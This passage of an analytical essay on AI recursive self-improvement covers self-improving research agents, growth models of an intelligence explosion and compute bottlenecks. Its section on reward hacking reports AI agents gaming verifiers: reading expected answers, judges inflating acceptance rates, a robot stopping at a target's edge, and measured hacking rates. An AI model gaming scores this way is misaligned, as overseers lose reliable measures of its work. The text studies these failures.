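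The researchers compared Dream-RSI with a system that kept the same starting strategy throughout. On two graphics-chip tasks, the other system needed 1.8 and 2.4 times as many attempts to produce equally fast programs. On two others, Dream-RSI's programs were 1.4 and 2.1 times as fast after a similar number of attempts. Results on other tasks were more mixed.

| Task | Unchanged strategy | Updated strategy |
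|---|---|---|
| Statistical solver, Gemini 3.1 Pro (lower is better) | 3,587 ms, 550 attempts | 2,931 ms, 317 attempts |
| Statistical solver, Gemini 3.7 Flash (lower is better) | 2,517 ms, 3,200 attempts | 2,351 ms, 1,879 attempts |
| Sum-difference problem (higher is better) | 1.144047 | 1.145427 |
| Autocorrelation problem (lower is better) | 1.456001 | 1.456375 |
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.635983 | 2.635983 |

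The solver times are averages over six datasets. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the whole improvement came from one large dataset, and the new solver was slower on the other five. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the new solver was faster on five of the six.

On one graphics-chip task, a strategy trained on all the stored trees scored 1.90, compared with 1.59 for one trained on only the latest tree. The simulator may get more useful as it grows, or the first strategy may have scored higher because it made 786 real attempts and the second only 430. A more efficient strategy may also weaken the next simulator, because fewer attempts give it less to replay. On the same task, the strategy cut its attempts from 110 to 50 per round, then increased them again when progress stalled.

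The comparison shows that updating the strategy can improve results over a whole run. It isn't a swap test, because the two searches build up different histories after the first round. The language model and the scoring also stay fixed, so the system gets better at choosing which ideas to pursue but not at generating them. Zheng and colleagues also used Dream-RSI to improve a harness, which raised its score on a set of command-line tasks from 72.5% to 80.9%. They didn't compare this result with an unchanged strategy because a second search would have cost over $100,000.

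### Training environments for AI research

Dream-RSI needs few resources because it reuses experiments that have already run. An agent learning to do AI research in general needs new experiments, and they have to be fast. AIDE² tested 99 rewrites in eight days, or about one every two hours. If each test had taken a month, running all 99 in sequence would have taken more than eight years.

However, short experiments can teach agents the wrong habits. *RSI-Master* (2026) reports the progress of four systems that spent 12 hours improving other models. In the last six hours, their average gains ranged from 1.8 to 6.4 points. An environment that stopped after six hours would have missed these differences and favoured agents that look for quick gains.

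Environments for research also need reliable verifiers. Tan and colleagues counted 55 working improvement loops across 22 fields, and 53 were in fields where success could be checked by tests, simulations or reproductions of earlier results. Much of AI research can be checked in these ways, but it is hard to verify whether an unusual idea deserves another month of work. AIDE² offers a useful design for work that can be checked. Its research agent sees one set of scores while it works, and its new code is kept or discarded based on a hidden set. Qu and colleagues likewise keep the final evaluation outside the environment that their system can edit.

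Finally, results have to hold at larger scale. A training method that helps a small model in a two-hour run may do nothing for a model a thousand times larger, so an agent that practises only on small models could become very good at finding methods that fail on large ones. MetaRSI-v1 provides some evidence about scale. Six leading models used it to improve their own harnesses and gained an average of 7.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, similar to the 8.3 points that the full system added for the much smaller Qwen model. But each model found its own changes, so this doesn't show that a discovery made on a small model will work on a large one. A training environment would need occasional large experiments to check that, and these would limit the loop's speed, as tests on real robots do.

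### When a better score makes a worse improver

Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. It can make even a swap test misleading. Suppose one improver finds real improvements that add 3 points, and another finds a way to read the expected answers, which adds 10 points. If the same faulty verifier scores both, the second improver wins and runs the next round, where it can look for more loopholes.

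Luck can produce a similar illusion. Suppose a system tests 99 changes, none of which helps, but every score contains some random error. The second score has a 1 in 2 chance of being the highest so far, the third has a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. A system that keeps every new record will therefore accept, on average,

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

useless changes. AIDE² accepted seven changes in its main run and two and four in its repeat runs, an average of 4.3. The number of accepted changes is therefore no evidence of progress. The better evidence is that the main run's final agent also improved on outside benchmarks.

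Chen and colleagues describe several systems whose scores were misleading. In one, the share of a model's answers accepted by its own judge rose from 72% to 94%, while the model's accuracy stayed at 20%. In another, a robot agent kept passing the tests for new skills but failed its main task for 123 rounds. It had learned to stop on the edge of the area that counted as reaching the target. The Mendel Gödel Machine, a self-modifying coding agent, gained 42 points on the tasks that guided its changes but only 10 and 13 on two other benchmarks.

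The AIDE² results are more encouraging. Srikanth and colleagues asked its agents to speed up small programs used in training AI models, a type of task that was not used in the loop. The agents saw only how fast each program ran by itself. The researchers then put the programs into real training runs to check whether they were still faster. They counted reward hacking in 55% of 38 cases for the first agent, 32% for the final agent and 39% for Weco's agent. The loop never directly rewarded honesty, but its hidden scores may have favoured agents whose solutions worked on unseen data. The final agent also repaired a scoring script that kept crashing, rather than trying to exploit the fault.

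### The case for expecting it anyway

Besides citing these few tests, a defender of premise 5 can argue that improving an agent consists largely of reading code, forming hypotheses, running experiments and interpreting the results. It would be surprising if a model became much better at all of these and no better at improving agents. This is essentially Good's argument that designing machines is one more intellectual activity. Some evidence also suggests that capable models make better use of the resources they receive. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026) compared the research ideas of 28 models with and without tools. The weakest quarter did slightly worse with tools, while the strongest quarter improved the most. However, this comparison covers only the ideas, which are just the start of a research project.

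The main evidence against this argument, from RSI-Env, is fairly weak. If the stronger models did badly because they stopped early, developers may be able to fix that by training them to keep working.

The argument from general skill supports the case for the simulator loop only if the simulated tasks resemble research, as coding tasks do, unlike the video games SIMA 2 plays. It also leaves open how large the effect would be, since an agent that is 10% more capable might be only 1% better at improving other agents. Laboratories' measurements of how much AI speeds up their own research are a broader check on the size of the effect.

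Researchers could test premise 5 for the simulator loop by taking several generations of agents from one loop and asking each to improve identical copies of the same few systems. Every generation would need the same budget and enough repeated runs to rule out luck. Final scores would have to come from hidden tasks, and some improvements would need testing on larger models. A control agent with the same amount of ordinary training would show whether the simulator was responsible. If later generations consistently produced larger gains than earlier ones and the control, premise 5 would have strong support. For improvement to keep accelerating, each generation would also have to outperform the one before by a margin that doesn't shrink toward zero.

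## From self-improvement to a singularity: the mathematics of growth

Even if each generation of agents outperforms the last at AI research, progress might accelerate only mildly, or each generation might take so long that the acceleration hardly matters. Premise 6 requires feedback that is both strong and fast enough for runaway growth, but many growth models cover only its strength.

### Three kinds of growth

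Let A be a measure of AI capability that grows at the rate

dA/dt = k·Aʳ

where t is time, k is a constant that sets the overall pace, and r determines how much faster a more capable system improves. If r is 0, capability rises by the same amount every year. If r is 1, a system with twice the capability improves twice as fast, and if r is 2, it improves four times as fast. The loop elasticity compares capability before and after a round, whereas r describes the speed of improvement in calendar time.

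Capability has to rise by A to double. At a rate of k·Aʳ, that takes time proportional to A/Aʳ = A^(1 − r), so each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to grow 1,000-fold | Time to grow a million-fold | Time to reach infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 20 years | 101 years | Never |
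| 1 | 1 | 10 years | 20 years | Never |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 years | 7.2 years | 7.7 years |
| 2 | 0.5 | Just under 2 years | Just under 2 years | 2 years |

When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, so growth is slower than exponential. When r is 1, growth is exponential. When r is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Small differences in r have large effects near the threshold. The growing quantity becomes infinite after about 145 years if r is 1.01, but never does if r is 0.99.

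Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anybody in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite this way. Researchers who use the equation usually expect it to stop matching reality before then. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a famous example to two thousand years of world population in 1960. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that their curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, and that the population was still finite a month before that date. Ord argues that a model can be useful over a limited range. Exponential curves describe the early growth of many things that later level off, and a curve with r above 1 could likewise describe AI progress across many orders of magnitude before it failed.

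The equation also can't describe loops that level off, as those with a low elasticity do, because under it capability rises without limit even if r is far below zero. A plateau requires an extra term that slows growth as capability approaches a ceiling.

### Where the exponent comes from

Several recent models of AI research start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

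dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers produce only 62% more. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate of A falls by 29% every time A doubles. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth is therefore slower than exponential.

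AI changes this because better software also provides more researchers. Suppose that AI does all the research, and let A be its efficiency, meaning how much research labour each unit of computing power provides. With computing power C, the total labour is L = C·A, so

dA/dt = δ · (C·A)^λ · A^(1 − β) = δ · C^λ · A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays constant, this is the first equation with r = 1 + λ − β. r is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β, meaning the extra researchers more than make up for ideas getting harder to find. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2 and efficiency reaches infinity, but raising β to 0.9 lowers r to 0.8, and then it never does.

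Many papers instead use r for the ratio λ/β, the returns to software research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The ratio and the exponent pass 1 at the same point but usually differ elsewhere. In the example with λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, the ratio is 1.4 and the exponent is 1.2.

The research organisation Forethought applies this type of model to AI in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The paper counts training data, training methods and harnesses as software, so better simulators would be one source of growth in A. But A measures efficiency rather than intelligence. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" because it adds more and more researchers of the same quality. This may underestimate what could happen, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. It could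 also overstate how useful the growth would be, because unlimited labour might achieve little in fields where no verifier can tell good work from bad.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equation with Aʳ, any growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity. Ord shows that this is a result of the equation's form, and gives a counterexample:

dA/dt = A · log A

Growth is now proportional to capability multiplied by its logarithm, so the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Measured in suitable units, the nth doubling takes roughly 1/n as long as the first. The total time is

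1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

which has no limit, although each term is smaller than the last. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take 2.9 years and a thousand take 7.5. Capability eventually overtakes every exponential, but it is finite on every date.

In general, if capability A grows at the rate f(A), the total time it takes to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A), and there is a singularity only if this integral is finite. The integral is finite for f(A) = A·(log A)², because successive doublings of A then take about 1 unit of time, then 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to 1.64.

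Growth at a rate of A·log A could occur if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers grew, perhaps by using other researchers' results. But even a modest amount of duplicated effort or increasing difficulty would slow growth below this rate. On this argument alone, Ord would give the possibility little attention. It becomes much more important once a model includes the time each cycle of the loop takes.

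### Ord's theorem

The equations above treat improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped to produce the next. Real feedback loops work in rounds. An agent has to finish building and training its successor before the successor can start work. Write Aₙ for capability after n rounds and Tₙ for the length of the nth round, which Ord calls the generation time. The theorem has two conditions. There is a singularity if, and only if,

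- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time, and
- the gains in capability add up without limit.

Each round adds a finite amount, so any finite number of rounds leaves capability finite. For capability to become infinite by a certain date, a loop has to complete infinitely many rounds before that date. Even infinitely many rounds leave capability finite if the gains shrink so fast that their total approaches a ceiling.

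A singularity requires capability to grow without limit and all the rounds of improvement to fit into a finite time, and exceeding one condition can't make up for failing the other. Suppose the first round takes a month, the nth takes 1/n months, and every round multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current level. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and the next value has 620 digits. There is still no singularity, because the total time for all the rounds is infinite. Now suppose the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 months and adds only 1/n to capability. All the rounds fit into about 101 months and the gains add up without limit, so there is a singularity, even though the first million rounds add only about 14 to capability.

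So a singularity requires the rounds to get shorter quickly, but it doesn't require the gains to grow. If rounds have a minimum length, a singularity is impossible however large the gains become. Growth can still be faster than exponential, and Ord expects it to be when gains grow quickly but rounds can't keep getting shorter.

Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a continuous model. In their model, research labour depends on past rather than current AI capability, because a new system can contribute only after it has been deployed. They prove that any fixed delay prevents a singularity, whatever the values of λ and β. With a three-month delay and their illustrative values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, a system that had improved 10-fold would reach 100-fold after 6.4 months, 10,000-fold after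 12.8 months and 100 million-fold after 19.2 months. The proof assumes that all feedback is delayed, so it doesn't cover a loop in which some feedback is instant.

Doubling times can be misleading here because they can shrink towards zero without a singularity. Suppose every round takes three months and squares the system's capability, so that it goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. The time per doubling falls from 3 months to 1.5, then 0.75, and so on towards zero. But each round still takes three months, so no singularity can occur.

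### Solomonoff's example with a floor

Solomonoff's speed explosion reaches infinity because it meets both of the theorem's conditions. Its rounds of two years, one year, six months and so on add up to four years, and computer speed doubles in each round. A small change is enough to prevent this, and the table compares Solomonoff's loop with one in which no round can take less than three months.

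| Round | Speed afterwards | Length without a floor | Finished without a floor | Finished with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 years | Year 2 | Year 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 year | Year 3 | Year 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 months | Year 3.5 | Year 3.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 3 months | Year 3.75 | Year 3.75 |
| 5 | 32 | 6½ weeks | Year 3.88 | Year 4 |
| 6 | 64 | 3 weeks | Year 3.94 | Year 4.25 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1½ days | Year 3.996 | Year 5.25 |
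| 20 | About 1 million | 2 minutes | 2 minutes before year 4 | Year 7.75 |

Without a floor, the twentieth round ends two minutes before the end of the fourth year, and infinitely many more rounds fit into those two minutes. With the floor, the loop runs the same way until the fourth round, then doubles its speed every three months for as long as improvements remain. This is ordinary exponential growth, but speed increases 16 times a year, compared with 1.4 times a year at the start. A lower floor would matter even less. If a round could take as little as a day, the two loops would be identical for ten rounds, by which time computers would be 1,024 times as fast.

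The version with rounds of two years, one year and six months is a simplification. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used continuous equations in which the cost of computing halves every four years at first, and every two years once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. The equations reach infinity after roughly 4.5, 11 or 21.5 years, depending on how much people spend on the machines. Solomonoff noted that such infinities usually mean the equations have broken down, and for the 11-year case he predicted growth of at least 100-fold instead.

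Ord thinks a minimum generation time is particularly likely and expects growth to go through several phases. Growth is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the research, generations get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, and it finally levels off near some ceiling. That ceiling could be far below the limits of intelligence itself. For example, it could come from the type of computer chip, the type of neural network or a lack of training data about some fields.

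### What takes time in a round of the simulator loop

Each round of the simulator loop includes writing environments, practising in them, training the new agent, collecting real data to correct the simulator and checking the results. Faster agents and computers can greatly shorten the writing and practice.

But the steps that are hard to speed up soon take up most of the round. Suppose a round takes 100 days, including 60 for writing environments and running simulated practice. If both became 100 times as fast, the round would still take almost 41 days. Even if they became instantaneous, the generation time would stay at 40 days until somebody shortened the other steps.

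Training is one of those other steps. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) puts a training run for a leading model at about three months. It argues that runs could get shorter, because a developer can use a doubling in efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time instead of training a better one. It roughly estimates that, without retraining, software efficiency would have to double five times before the pace of software progress doubled. Halving the training time as well would take a sixth doubling, so retraining would slow the acceleration by only about 20%.

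The delay is much longer if training runs are still long when AI takes over the research. In one of Forethought's spreadsheet models, capability reaches infinity after about 5 months without retraining, compared with 10 months if the system is retrained and the first run takes 30 days, and 16 months if the first run takes 100 days. But these models retrain the system continuously and set no minimum length for training, so they leave out the obstacle that would prevent a singularity. They also assume that developers can spread the work of a shorter run over more chips. This gets harder as runs shrink, since each update to a network starts from the result of the previous one.

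Some improvements don't need retraining. An agent can rewrite its harness in minutes, and Forethought reports that a single such improvement after the main training run often raises performance in a particular field as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. These changes could provide the fast channel that Li and colleagues' proof leaves out. Ord expects them to run out quickly, because they affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. Co-Harness fits this expectation, since its harness improved little after its first working version.

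Real-world data collection is harder to speed up. A robot takes about as long to stack cups no matter how clever its designer is, and a study of whether a customer stays for a year takes a year. More robots can collect more data at once, but they can't shorten a single trial. Validation is also hard to speed up, for similar reasons. Li and colleagues note that OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 and withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check, but others didn't, and mathematicians also have to understand a result before they can build on it. Most AI research has no equivalent of a proof checker, and some training methods fail only after long runs.

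Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that these bottlenecks would slow an intelligence explosion without stopping its acceleration. For example, AI systems now learn from demonstrations by human experts and from environments based on software that people wrote. Once they surpass the experts, they will have to create better examples themselves, which takes more work. But if this makes every step of improvement take 50% longer, each step is still shorter than the one before.

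The argument is correct for obstacles that multiply the length of a round. If every round in Solomonoff's example takes 50% longer, the rounds last 3, 1.5, 0.75 years and so on, and growth becomes infinite after six years instead of four. But if an obstacle adds a fixed time to every round, such as one week for tests in the real world, infinitely many rounds take infinitely long, and there is no singularity. Work that AI systems do themselves, such as writing better examples, multiplies the length of a round because faster systems finish it sooner, while waiting for a robot, a customer or a chemical reaction adds a fixed time.

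Two things could shorten that fixed time. The first is better learning methods, which could extract more from each real trial. Forethought expects AI systems to discover such methods inside data centres, and argues that they would work elsewhere because learning methods transfer much better than trained networks do. AlphaZero's learning method mastered both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go well. The second is easy access to the real setting, which a loop that improves AI research has because it practises the work its developers do every day. Its fixed time could therefore be hours or days, rather than the months a robotics loop might need. A fixed time that short would still rule out a mathematical singularity, but it would allow a great deal of acceleration first.

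### Scores that can reach infinity harmlessly

Even a measured singularity wouldn't necessarily mean that anything extraordinary had happened. Suppose a system makes an error in 10% of its working hours, and developers reduce that share by two percentage points a year.

| Year | Hours with an error | Average hours between errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 |
| 1 | 8% | 12.5 |
| 2 | 6% | 16.7 |
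| 3 | 4% | 25 |
| 4 | 2% | 50 |
| 5 | 0% | Infinite |

The right-hand column follows the same type of curve as the 1960 population forecast and reaches infinity after five years, while the middle column shows the same system progressing steadily to perfect reliability. Ord compares this to what physicists call a coordinate singularity, an infinity that comes from the choice of measure and disappears with a different one.

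This applies to one of the best-known measures of AI progress, the time horizon used by the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. A model with an infinite time horizon could complete tasks of the tested kind however long they were. It might still learn slowly from experience or lack originality, and another model might do the same tasks with far less computing power. A longer time horizon also doesn't by itself shorten the generation time, because it measures the length of the tasks a system can handle, not how fast the system works.

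Whether growth is faster than exponential can also depend on the measure. Chess programs improve roughly linearly on the Elo scale, which is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. A singularity depends less on the measure, because when a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm. It disappears only on a scale with a maximum, such as reliability. An infinity would count as evidence for premise 6 only if it occurred on a scale that measures what AI systems can do generally, and especially how fast they can improve their successors.

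### What a stretch of data can show

Suppose capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. In the equation with Aʳ, growth rates that keep rising imply a singularity. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would be about 310 times as high after a year and would never become infinite. Ord concludes that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out a singularity unless researchers already know what form the growth takes, because both conditions of the theorem depend on everything that happens later. A period in which r is above 1 is only weak evidence for continued acceleration.

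Detecting the acceleration itself may also take a long time. Li and colleagues model progress as a series of ideas that arrive at random and come faster as capability rises. Their idealized observer sees each idea arrive and knows the initial rate and exactly how much each idea should speed up the next. It must decide whether progress is accelerating or steadily exponential, with at most a 5% chance of error in either case. The model uses their illustrative λ and β, has no delays and starts with capability doubling about every four and a half months.

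| Effect of each idea on capability | Ideas needed to decide | Average time of the decision | Average time left before infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it by 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| Raises it by 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubles it | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |

An observer can recognize the acceleration with more than half the time before the singularity remaining if progress consists of many small ideas, but almost too late to use the evidence if it consists of a few large ones. Real observers would do worse, since they see published models and papers rather than every idea, and don't know the initial rate. Large ideas also make the singularity's date uncertain, even for an observer who knows the model exactly. When each idea doubles capability, capability becomes infinite between 9.7 and 31.9 months after the start in 90% of cases.

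Generation time is easier to observe than the future of a growth curve, and it gives evidence of how far the acceleration could go. Ord suggests that governments could require leading developers to report how long each round takes, especially for the main training run and for reinforcement learning. For the simulator loop, useful reports would list the time spent on simulated practice and on real-world tests separately, since generation time could get close to zero only if both fell.

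### Dangerous speed without a singularity

Much of the concern about an intelligence explosion would remain even without infinite or accelerating growth. If AI research ran ten times as fast as it would with people alone, each year would bring a decade of progress. The growth curve would keep its shape and have no singularity, but Ord argues that this speedup would create many of the same dangers. Governments, safety researchers and the public would have a tenth of the time to respond to each new capability. New models would differ more from the ones before, leaving fewer chances to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems. A developer a few months ahead of its rivals would have a lead worth years of human research.

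Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model this kind of finite acceleration. Their model limits how efficient software can become, so capability can't go to infinity. They still estimate a 60% chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one. Solomonoff considered a larger acceleration, asking how a scientific community 100 times as large would affect society. He compared the effect to people receiving relativity, quantum mechanics, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and computers in a single year.

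Developers could choose to slow such growth, for instance by moving some AI researchers from capabilities to safety and oversight. In Li and colleagues' model without delays, moving a fixed share only postpones the singularity. To turn the singularity into exponential growth, the share has to rise with capability, reaching 47% when AI is ten times as capable as at the start and 85% when it is a thousand times as capable. Slowing growth this much may still not keep AI under control. In another of their examples, the share working on oversight approaches 100% and capability grows only exponentially, but oversight still falls further behind because progress in oversight gets harder too quickly.

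## How strong the returns are and what holds them back

The growth equations give the condition for runaway growth, but whether AI research meets it depends largely on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Economists try to estimate this from the history of software. Their usual measure is the returns to software research, the ratio λ/β, which is different from the exponent r in the growth equation.

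### Why 1 is the threshold

Eth and Davidson of Forethought explain the threshold with a simple model. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and computing power never changes. Two papers double software efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, which is faster than the first doubling even though it took more work. If every doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, each takes three-quarters as long, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. If every doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing.

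When returns equal 1, each doubling takes twice as much effort as the last, and progress neither speeds up nor slows down. The long-run returns are about 1.7 in the accelerating example and 0.6 in the slowing one. The threshold of 1 applies only while computing power stays fixed. Extra chips would run more AI researchers, so progress could accelerate even with returns below 1.

Software can still improve rapidly for a while when returns are below the threshold. If the first doubling takes a month and the returns are 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in the first year, although each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. If the returns are 3 instead, the second doubling takes 19 days and the fourth less than eight.

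### Estimates from the history of software

When software efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, the returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if efficiency doubles every year and effort doubles every two years, the returns are 2. Most of the estimates Forethought uses come from Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and co-authors at the research group Epoch AI.

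| Field | Central estimate of returns |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of training data) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical constraints | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these to leading AI systems. Its 90% range, 0.8 to 2.4, includes values on both sides of the threshold. The estimate measures effort by the number of researchers in the field. It also concerns the cost of training a system, whereas the number of AI researchers a developer can run depends on the cost of running one.

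Eth and Davidson then adjust for what such estimates omit. Better harnesses and fine-tuning might increase the returns by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities might do the same, so their best guess for the returns becomes 1 to 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 because computing power grew throughout the historical period but would stay fixed in their scenario. These adjustments are judgements, and they are large enough to change whether the estimate implies that progress speeds up or slows down.

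For language models, Cunningham and colleagues use a return of about 1, because both software efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled each year. But the estimates of software progress they collect vary widely. The table shows the return each estimate implies if research effort doubled or tripled every year.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Returns if effort doubles | Returns if effort triples |
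|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training, small models) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (initial training, largest models) | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (initial training, another estimate) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (all software) | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (all software, newer estimate) | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Effort may now be growing much faster than this. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Counting those agents as researchers would lower the estimated returns unless software progress had sped up to match. The method also assumes steady growth, which may no longer hold.

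Ho and Whitfill conclude in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the data and assumptions behind this debate are shakier than most people realize. The evidence neither establishes nor rules out returns above 1.

### Can research labour replace computing power?

A million AI researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. The historical estimates can't show how well research would go without a growing supply, and some past improvements may have depended on it. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from Gundlach and co-authors that algorithmic progress has mainly helped large training runs. They illustrate an extreme case with

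C = min(A, T) · T

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If T is 100, improving A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but improving it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until T rises too. The pattern may also have a less discouraging explanation. Developers expected ever larger computers, so they had little reason to look for algorithms that work best on a fixed number of chips.

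Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, study how well labour can replace computing power in research. Their model combines the two into effective research effort. If both have equal weight, the formula is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where F is research effort, K is computing power for experiments and L is labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The table shows what happens to research effort if labour grows and computing power doesn't.

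| σ | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 3.8 times | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 32 times | No limit |
| 2.58 | 330 times | No limit |

If σ is above 1, returns above the usual threshold of 1 are enough for an explosion. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, the returns have to exceed 2. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so an explosion would require progress to get so much easier as software improves that a fixed number of human researchers could cause one by themselves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

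Even with compute bottlenecks, software progress can still speed up a lot. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives a limit of about 30-fold when ρ is −0.2 (σ = 0.83). At that limit, a year of software progress would take less than two weeks.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. When computing power became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used far more of it per employee. This gives an estimate of 2.58, which means computing power and labor can easily replace each other.

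But as models grow, experiments may have to grow with them. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version that counts how many experiments a company can run near the size of its largest model. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers add almost nothing without extra experiments. The same data support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as the input.

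The data are also weak. The headcounts include operations and product staff, and the study assumes that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training each year. That ratio comes from a single news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The definitions may differ, but the gap shows how little outsiders know. Using the wrong ratio could bias the results if the true ratio changed over time. The second version is especially vulnerable because it effectively assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

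Forethought offers several replies to the bottleneck argument. More efficient software lets each experiment use less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them. AI researchers could also choose experiments more carefully, stop them as soon as the result is clear, and extrapolate from small ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

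These replies work well if experiments can stay the same size. They are weaker if researchers always need experiments near the frontier, because more efficient software also leads to more ambitious frontier models. In the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model, these two effects cancel out. A fixed thousandfold saving from extrapolating from small experiments would allow more research before the limit applied, but it wouldn't change the conditions for an explosion. To remove the limit, researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

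An experiment could provide better evidence than another analysis of company records. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, using AI agents as the labour to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both.

### Feedback through chips and money

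AI could increase computing power by helping design better chips and by generating income to pay for more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these feedback loops together. Growth becomes explosive if their combined strength overcomes the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, even if no single loop is strong enough. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other research sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

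Historical returns look higher for hardware than for software. Forethought estimates returns of about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for AI chips, though it warns that both figures may be too high. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives subjective odds of about 50% that the software loop could sustain acceleration alone, 65% for the chip technology loop and 80% for the chip production loop.

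Stronger loops are probably also slower. A new harness can take seconds to test, while Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Chips and money could relieve a shortage of computing power over several years, but probably not during an explosion that lasts months.

### How much a better model speeds up research

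Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether the software loop is strong enough now. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On past trends, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. With returns of 1, the next doubling needs twice as much research effort, so each added point has to raise research effort by roughly 15%.

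The best evidence Cunningham and colleagues found suggests that productivity rises about 9% for each point AI models gain. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI made them four times as productive after the company's models had gained 16 points, and 9% compounded 16 times gives a factor of about four. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is probably too high, so the true rate may be lower. They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to keep accelerating without more human researchers or chips.

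This conclusion is sensitive to both numbers. If the returns were 2, the threshold would be about 8% per point, and 9% would exceed it. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and if the whole gain had come from the last eight points, each would have been worth about 19%. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to grow, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. But they also note that several researchers have observed that AI systems working alone may quickly run out of easy improvements.

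### What better simulators would add

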